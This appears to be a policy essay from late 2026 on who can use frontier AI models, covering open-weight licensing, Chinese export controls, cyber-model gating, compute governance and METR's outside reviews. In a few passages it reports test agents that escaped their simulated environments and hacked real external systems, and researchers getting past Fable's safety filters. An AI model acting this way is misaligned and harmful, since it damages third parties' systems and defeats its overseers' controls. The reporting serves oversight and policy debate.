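Training a strong model is expensive, and once the developer publishes the weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model without paying the developer. One answer is a license that lets most people use the model freely but charges large hosts. Suppose a host sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $1 per million, and the license gives the developer 10% of the revenue. The developer would get $1 million a month from that host, so earning back a $100 million training cost would take more than eight years, and a better model will arrive within months. The developer would need many such hosts, and it could not easily detect companies that run the model privately.

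As of April 2026, licenses had not been getting steadily stricter. Epoch AI lists some restrictions on the use of Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, but none on Kimi K2.5 or K2.6. A developer that wants more revenue can also keep its best model closed. Alibaba already keeps some models closed, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, which it offers only through an API.

The Chinese government may influence the supply of open-weight models more than the market does. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source at a conference in Shanghai.

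The Chinese government has long wanted both openness and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it had not yet decided how to balance them. Some observers took Xi's speech as a promise that open releases would continue, but Webster points out that Xi's next theme was security and control. Cheung and Wang expected a three-tier compromise in which developers could freely publish models with basic capabilities, the government would review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

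The draft export controls of October 16 look somewhat like that compromise. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports, including some involving large models, agents and computing clusters. The outright bans would cover technology that few developers would have published anyway. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would apply to the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defense, central government work or critical infrastructure.

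The rules for ordinary models matter more here. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposed controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through an API, a website or an app. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) adds that technology already in the public domain through open-source releases would be exempt.

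That exemption protects Kimi K3 and all other models already published. It doesn't clearly protect the next model, which isn't in the public domain until it is published. If a new model contained restricted technology, its developer might need a license to publish the weights but not to sell access through an API. Even a simple license requirement lets officials refuse permission and gives developers another reason to choose the API. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, calls the draft a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open-weight models.

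The draft restrictions could also have very little effect. The ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and Chinese developers have gained foreign customers largely because their models are cheap and open. Public comments on the draft were due by November 15. The effect will depend on which technologies the final list restricts and how often officials refuse a license.

If China did stop new releases, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind every month. The American alternatives are weaker. In late April 2026, China's Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points behind the best closed model, and the American gpt-oss-120b was almost 19 points behind. A closed model first matched gpt-oss-120b's score in December 2024, so anyone who had to switch to it from Kimi K2.6 would have gone from five months behind to sixteen. Newer American models might narrow that gap,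 and Meta could narrow it much further by releasing the weights of a model as strong as Muse Spark.

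## Who can use the strongest models, and is that democratization?

In late 2026 almost anyone who can pay can use a frontier model for most purposes, but only organizations that the developers have vetted can use the strongest models' full skills in cybersecurity and biology. AI companies often say they are "democratizing" AI. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by the word, and *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings.

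| Meaning | Goal | A company's version of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | More people can use AI | Microsoft planned to put AI into every application |
| Development | More people can build or adapt AI | Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator |
| Profits | More people share the income from AI | Microsoft's Kevin Scott said it would be a failure if a handful of West Coast companies got most of the value |
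| Governance | More people help decide how companies build, use and share AI | OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted the governance of very advanced AI to be "widely and fairly shared" |

These goals can conflict. If the public votes to keep a dangerous model out of general use, the vote makes governance more democratic but restricts use. Seger and colleagues would put governance first, because they think wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when that is all a speaker means. AI researchers often use "democratization" as loosely as companies do. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a large study of AI papers, found that the papers mostly use the word to mean access, often with little theory behind it.

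### Use has spread, though unevenly

Companies' strongest argument that they are democratizing AI is the number of people who use it. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September 2026, or about 2 billion a day. If the average user opened it five times a day, that would be about 400 million people daily. In June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The model was three days old, so the company was presumably counting everyone who could use it.

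People in poorer countries get less from the strongest models. Seger and colleagues point out that some regions need better internet access first, and a price that looks low in California can be high elsewhere. At $40 per million tokens, an agent that writes 500,000 tokens with Fable 5.2 costs $20, which is two days' pay for someone who earns $10 a day. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that closed models often cost more and suit non-Western countries less well than open-weight ones, and that many of those countries are adopting Chinese open-weight models.

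Even subscribers in rich countries may get little access to the strongest model. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic's more expensive plans would include Fable 5 at about half the usual limits. Subscribers on the cheaper paid plans would get a one-time $100 credit and then have to buy more. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same price in September. At that price, the $100 credit would have paid for four of those agent tasks. Anthropic attributed the changing terms to unexpectedly high demand.

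### Adapting a model is easier than building one

Dozens of developers publish open-weight models, and a small team can adapt one to its own language or business. Emad Mostaque defended open models on these grounds when he ran Stability AI, saying that nobody besides the Vietnamese knows what is best for people in Vietnam.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of training a frontier model is in the billions of dollars. He adds that universities can barely get access to state-of-the-art systems that grew out of their own research. A few years ago, volunteers built the language model BLOOM in about a year with French government funding. Konwinski wants a much larger version of that effort, in which governments, donors and companies would give independent researchers frontier-scale compute.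 He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private labs.

Many outside developers gained from Meta's open releases, but they depended on Meta's choices and had no say when it changed its policy. In 2022 Meta used the word "democratizing" when it shared a language model called OPT-175B with researchers. In 2023 it offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to people it approved, and someone leaked them a week later. Meta later published its Llama weights openly, but in 2026 it did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

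Widder, West and Whittaker made a broader criticism in a 2023 paper, *Open (For Business)*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes. People hoped open-source software would spread power because a programmer with an ordinary computer could use and improve it. They argue that AI differs because it depends on specialized and costly resources that a few large technology companies hold. Publishing a model doesn't give its users chips, so "open" AI can leave power with those companies.

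I think Widder, West and Whittaker are right about who controls the chips, and Kimi K3 fits their argument well. Anyone may download it, but most users would have to rent chips from a cloud company to run it. Still, open weights weaken the control that a model's developer has over its users, because they give customers a cheap alternative that no developer can take back.

### There are few profits to share

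Scott's test is hard for the industry to pass because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have their headquarters on the West Coast. But customers also get value that never appears in a company's income, because falling prices let them get the same work done for much less, wherever they are.

The developers make little or no profit yet, so plans for sharing profits would only take effect later. Seger and colleagues discuss one such plan, the Windfall Clause, which is a binding promise to donate part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion in the spring was less than 3% of that threshold, even before subtracting costs.

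Governments could tax AI profits long before they got that large. But the United States would be in the best position to do so, and a country with no AI company of its own would have to hope that others shared the money.

### Who decides?

The public could influence AI companies in several ways, from ordinary laws to assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery, who hear from experts before making recommendations. According to Seger and colleagues, Meta has run such assemblies on some difficult questions and extended them to a nearly global scale. But AI companies usually decide for themselves which models to release and to whom. In 2026 they made such decisions about models that could break into other people's software, and the US government began to take part.

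On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to sell to the public. It said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

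Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

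By June 2, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries would join, bringing the total to about 200. The new organizations included companies that supply software to hospitals and utilities. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organizations.

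A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. When Fable's filters detected a risky question about cybersecurity or biology, they sent it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters to catch many harmless questions too, so that a person who got slightly past them would probably still not get anything dangerous.

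### The June export order

Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not include a detailed explanation of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and was a Glasswing partner, alerted senior White House officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the weakness exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models the company tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If so, the order took Fable away from everyone to prevent something people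 could already do with a model they could download.

Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

The order affected some organizations more than others. Techzine reports that some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, including Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been about to join Glasswing but learned that it would not get access. On June 26 the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to the other partners in the US and abroad.

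White House offices made a similar demand of OpenAI before its next release, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

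OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted, whereas Anthropic had been under a legal order. But in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote "We believe in broad access" and argued that such restrictions keep the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the company released the model generally on July 9, so the public waited 13 days.

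An elected government had gained some control over decisions that companies used to make alone, which could count as more democratic governance. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. But no such process existed in June, when officials were still working out how to judge new models. The foreign users named in the order also could not vote for the government that issued it.

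### The case for gating

A flaw stops being useful to attackers once developers have fixed it and people have installed the fix, so defenders gain from every week they have a strong model and attackers don't. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and that some might release them without safeguards. On the day of the April announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted the case for a delay, in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

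The public can benefit from a restricted model without using it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that could design either medicines or poisons. A few approved researchers could use it, and everyone could have the medicines. Similarly, the OpenBSD repair protects anyone who installs it.

In August, Anthropic applied this idea more widely by putting Mythos 5 inside other security products. A company can use these products to scan its own code and get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but it can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is riskier because a malicious user can try to steer the model. This seems to me the most promising form of gating because it spreads the benefits to many more organizations without giving them direct access to the model.

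How much a delay helps depends on how fast people can repair software. Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 1,250 a week. If they kept finding flaws at that rate and developers fixed 750 a week, the backlog would reach 13,000 after six months. Another week of delay would allow 750 more repairs, as would hiring enough people to double the pace for a week. Anthropic agrees that checking and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck, and in August it offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software.

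### The case against it

Gating a model lets its developer decide which organizations gain an advantage from it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic described its criteria in general terms but did not publish the full list of those it accepted, so outsiders could not check how it compared applicants.

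Anthropic initially favored companies that were already powerful. The launch partners included Nvidia and three of the five hyperscalers, along with the large security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. A start-up selling a competing security product would have had to do without Mythos or hope to get access later. Anthropic had a good reason to start with big companies, because their software runs on so many computers, but this gave them the kind of competitive edge that the OECD warned about.

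Developers can also use their control for purposes that have less to do with public safety. Anthropic originally had Fable 5 give weaker answers to people suspected of using it to train other models, without telling them. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible two days after launch. Konwinski objected that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a private company's approval to do advanced work.

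Government control also creates problems. The Stimson Center notes that the June order followed a public dispute over military use of Claude, and warns that officials could use safety rules to punish companies that displease them. It also worries that other countries will conclude that Washington can take American models away from them. They might then turn to Chinese models, which would defeat part of the purpose of restricting American ones.

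In *Cut Off*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects this dependence to get worse. He argues that selling access to an AI model is unlike selling software because each new customer uses scarce chips. If there aren't enough chips, developers have to choose whom to serve, and a foreign government's business may not be worth the trouble. He suggests that US allies offer cheap energy to American data centers in exchange for guaranteed access. A company that broke its promise would lose the power supply to an expensive data center.

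So far, the best capabilities have not kept getting more expensive, contrary to Leicht's prediction. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, and its much stronger successor, Mythos 5.2, costs $40. The public also got Mythos-level skills in most areas without waiting for a new generation of models. But Leicht was right that governments and developers would become more selective about access to cybersecurity capabilities.

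The Stimson Center, which criticizes gating, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind. It objects that restrictions take attention from repairs and stronger defenses, and it notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency. A restriction that ends after a few months and leaves software safer is much easier to defend than one that becomes permanent.

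### Who has access in late 2026

| Model or service | Who can use it | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 | The general public | Filters on cybersecurity and biology |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans, and programmers through the API | Usage limits that depend on the plan |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer filters | Security professionals whom Anthropic has approved | A choice of three levels of access |
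| Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has approved | Anthropic normally keeps their data for 30 days |
| Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2 | Large businesses that subscribe | Users get flaws and repairs, not direct use of Mythos |

OpenAI makes its smaller models widely available soon after they are ready. According to its October 26 release notes, GPT-6.1 Terra went to individual subscribers, businesses, schools and programmers at the same time. Anthropic now also releases the public and restricted versions of its models together.

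The two versions of Anthropic's latest model differ only where the safeguards apply. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version would be almost as useful to a historian or an accountant, but it could be much less useful to a hospital's security team because the filters block some of the work the team needs to do.

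That team can now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. In October, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to more security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into it. The program is still far from reaching everyone who may need it. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and only about 200 organizations had Mythos then. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but seven months later people who wanted Mythos still had to apply to Anthropic.

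## Does concentration make AI easier to oversee?

A government that wants to inspect or stop frontier AI models needs to deal with only a few companies, and several laws and bills depend on that. But those companies know far more about their models than officials do. In 2026, the most thorough published outside reviews happened only because a company agreed to them.

### Why governments would start with compute

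AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, because officials can detect and measure it, restrict who gets it, and control it at its source.

Frontier training is detectable because it takes a huge number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate in practice, 100,000 of them would need almost five months to do that many. They would draw between 115 and 210 megawatts, judging by the efficiency of the data centers in Abilene and Horinger. Satellite images show the cooling equipment for a site that size, which is how Cottier and Bye measured Horinger.

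A seller can refuse to ship a chip, and a chip in one data center can't be in another. Anyone who obtains an algorithm or a model's weights, by contrast, can copy them as often as they like. Compute is also easy to express as a number:

training compute = number of chips × useful calculations per second × seconds

At the same rate, 10,000 H100s running for 29 days do 10²⁵ calculations, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

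A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia and TSMC depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can set rules for one of these companies can affect nearly every buyer. US export controls are the largest test of this approach so far, and China's share of the world's compute has been falling. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and centralize power.

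### More companies that could refuse

Control of the supply chain also gives companies leverage over one another. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an imaginary industry in which one company makes all the chips, another trains all the base models, and three others provide operating systems, training data and fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to particular tasks). If any of the five became alarmed, it could slow the rest down, because they would have no other supplier.

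Suppose each of the five companies has a 30% chance of being cautious enough to act, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a single company owned all five layers, the chance would be 30%. AI Impacts therefore favors mergers between competitors but not between companies at different layers, which is roughly the opposite of what competition authorities prefer.

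The real industry is less favorable. Google is vertically integrated, so it has fewer suppliers that could refuse to help. Suppliers' decisions also aren't independent, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all earn more when their customers train larger models. Amazon did warn the White House about a weakness in Fable 5 in June 2026. But Amazon also sells its own models, and a company that can slow another down for safety can also do it to hurt a rival.

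### Ways around compute controls

More efficient training is probably the most serious problem for compute controls. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 after training with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is below the EU's threshold, and 10,000 H100s could finish the training in 17 days. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

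A government could lower the threshold each year to keep catching the same capability, but it would then have to watch more developers. With chips rented at $3 an hour each, a run of 10²⁵ calculations already costs only about $21 million. Compute controls are better suited to the newest capabilities, which usually appear first at the developers with the most chips. These controls give a government some months to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap.

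Smuggling and foreign chips also weaken the controls. Epoch's lowest estimate for smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three training runs with 100,000 chips each. But the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and someone would have to bring them together. American controls can't restrict Huawei's chips once Huawei has made them, though its output is still small.

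A developer could also spread a training run over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes and continue. This usually makes training somewhat less efficient. But 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites would need only 6 to 10 megawatts per site, and sites that small are much harder to notice from above. Sales records would still show who had bought the chips.

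Even when officials find a data center, they can't tell from outside whether it is training a frontier model or recommending videos, so they would need records from the owner or the customer. Concentration helps because the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute and could report any customer that rents enough chips for a large training run.

### Laws written for a few developers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so these duties could still apply to Kimi K2.5. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

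In the United States, an executive order of June 2 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models, according to the Stimson Center. Members of Congress have proposed three larger measures, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

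| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Notable powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since August | Evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US order of June 2 | Executive order | Screen selected models for up to 30 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
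| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Place government evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow |

These powers would be hard to use on many developers. If five developers each released four models a year and every screening took 30 days, officials would have one or two models to examine at any time. With the 85 developers whose models had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025, they would have about 28. The SAFE AI Act would need even more staff. Putting ten evaluators in each of 85 companies would take 850 people with skills that the companies are also competing for.

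Screening before release also misses what happens while a developer is still testing a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. Evaluators working inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing this than officials who waited for the finished model.

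It may soon become clear whether Europe's law covers such cases. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption protects this kind of testing.

### When regulators depend on the companies

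Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Concentration can encourage it, because a large company gains more from each political victory. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year. With five equal companies, each would save $200 million by defeating it and could afford many lobbyists. With a thousand, each would save $1 million, and most would leave the lobbying to others.

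A company may also lobby for regulation on terms that suit it. In October, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He considered the draft stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. So far, Anthropic hasn't got the override it proposed, since none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

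The US government has a harder time getting technical expertise than winning a vote in Congress. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. That may be an exaggeration, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models. But if only one or two agencies can check a company's technical claims, the others have to trust what they are told.

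A company can also become too important to restrain. Government security teams now use Mythos to protect their own systems, so an order to withdraw it would hurt the government too. A government that wants economic growth may hesitate to slow investment in chips and data centers. But Anthropic is not yet too important to restrain, because the June 12 export order took its best models away from customers for more than two weeks.

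More public access to models could reduce officials' dependence on the companies. The Stimson Center argues that restricting models makes AI less transparent, because only the developer of a closed model is responsible for finding its problems, while many outside programmers can examine an open one. But those programmers still could not examine the company's internal tests or monitoring.

### What outsiders learned at Anthropic

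METR's work shows how much an outside evaluator can learn when companies cooperate. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Those companies' AI labs accounted for about 90% of the compute that Epoch attributed to the five American labs in December 2025. If the industry had been split among dozens of developers, METR, a small nonprofit, could not have covered so much of it.

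The terms of METR's access to Anthropic changed over the year. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 for a test published on September 1. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

METR's staff based an October review of misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples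 out of the public version of its report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

In November METR had much more access, studying extensive internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But readers saw much less of what it found, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which is much better than removing it without telling readers. Still, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether it chose the right one.

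METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said the company's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

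METR's involvement also had an unplanned benefit, because Anthropic had to look at its records again to show them to an outsider. Anthropic had found three of the four hacking incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. While gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the scan had missed and found the fourth incident there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

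In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

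METR's published criticisms are evidence against the idea that social ties have made it too polite. Gyges is right about its lack of authority, though. METR can't order anything, whereas a bank supervisor can read confidential records and order changes even if the bank objects. A government evaluator with a bank supervisor's powers could also study the redacted evidence without publishing it, which would address Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the voluntary White House Accord won't necessarily have these powers.

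### The request to stop breaking codes

In late 2026, the NSA took advantage of the small number of leading labs to influence research that no law clearly covered. Earlier, in July, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

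Later discoveries did affect systems in use. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

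On December 2, three government offices announced that AI companies had made "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged people who run the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They would not publish their methods, and they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

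The statement didn't mention a pause, and VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to one. Anonymous sources in a Reuters article, which The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three companies had paused. They said Google's work had been almost at a standstill since November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, the companies' statement is a little odd, because it approvingly cites an argument against slowing such research.

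That argument comes from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports disclosing discoveries carefully and coordinating closely with security agencies. She objects to slowing the research itself, because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. People trust an encryption method after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

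How much time a pause gains depends on what the discoveries require. If a clever idea and a good model are enough, other developers may soon make the same discoveries, since open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders' cyber skills by four to seven months. If the discoveries take an enormous amount of compute, few others could repeat them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's view, but both have far more chips than almost anyone else. A pause does protect against theft, because China can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. VandeHei says theft was one of the intelligence officials' fears.

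Meanwhile, defenders have to move their systems to the new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take them several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital or town council will probably take longer, and the pause might keep it from learning which of its systems are weakest.

The NSA had only three companies to persuade, so it could make its request privately, and the secret held for months. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. But the public can't check whether they had good reasons for blocking a model or treated one company more leniently than another.

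The NSA is now considering stricter rules. The Jerusalem Post reports that people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and that the agency might get a first look at any important finding. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions. A first look would help officials warn people whose systems were at risk, but the NSA also breaks codes, so it might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret. The US government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

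## Do fewer developers race less?

A government can watch three leading labs more easily than thirty, but three labs can still push one another to cut corners. In most economic models of the AI race, developers take more risks as their number grows. Even two developers are enough for a dangerous race if they are close in capability and don't trust each other. In 2025 and 2026, companies blamed competition for some of their safety decisions, though we can't tell from this whether two labs would have raced less than three.

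### A race in which safety costs speed

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, meaning how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

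Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

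The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team, so it chooses a safety level of *d* ÷ *e*, or 1 if *d* is larger than *e*.

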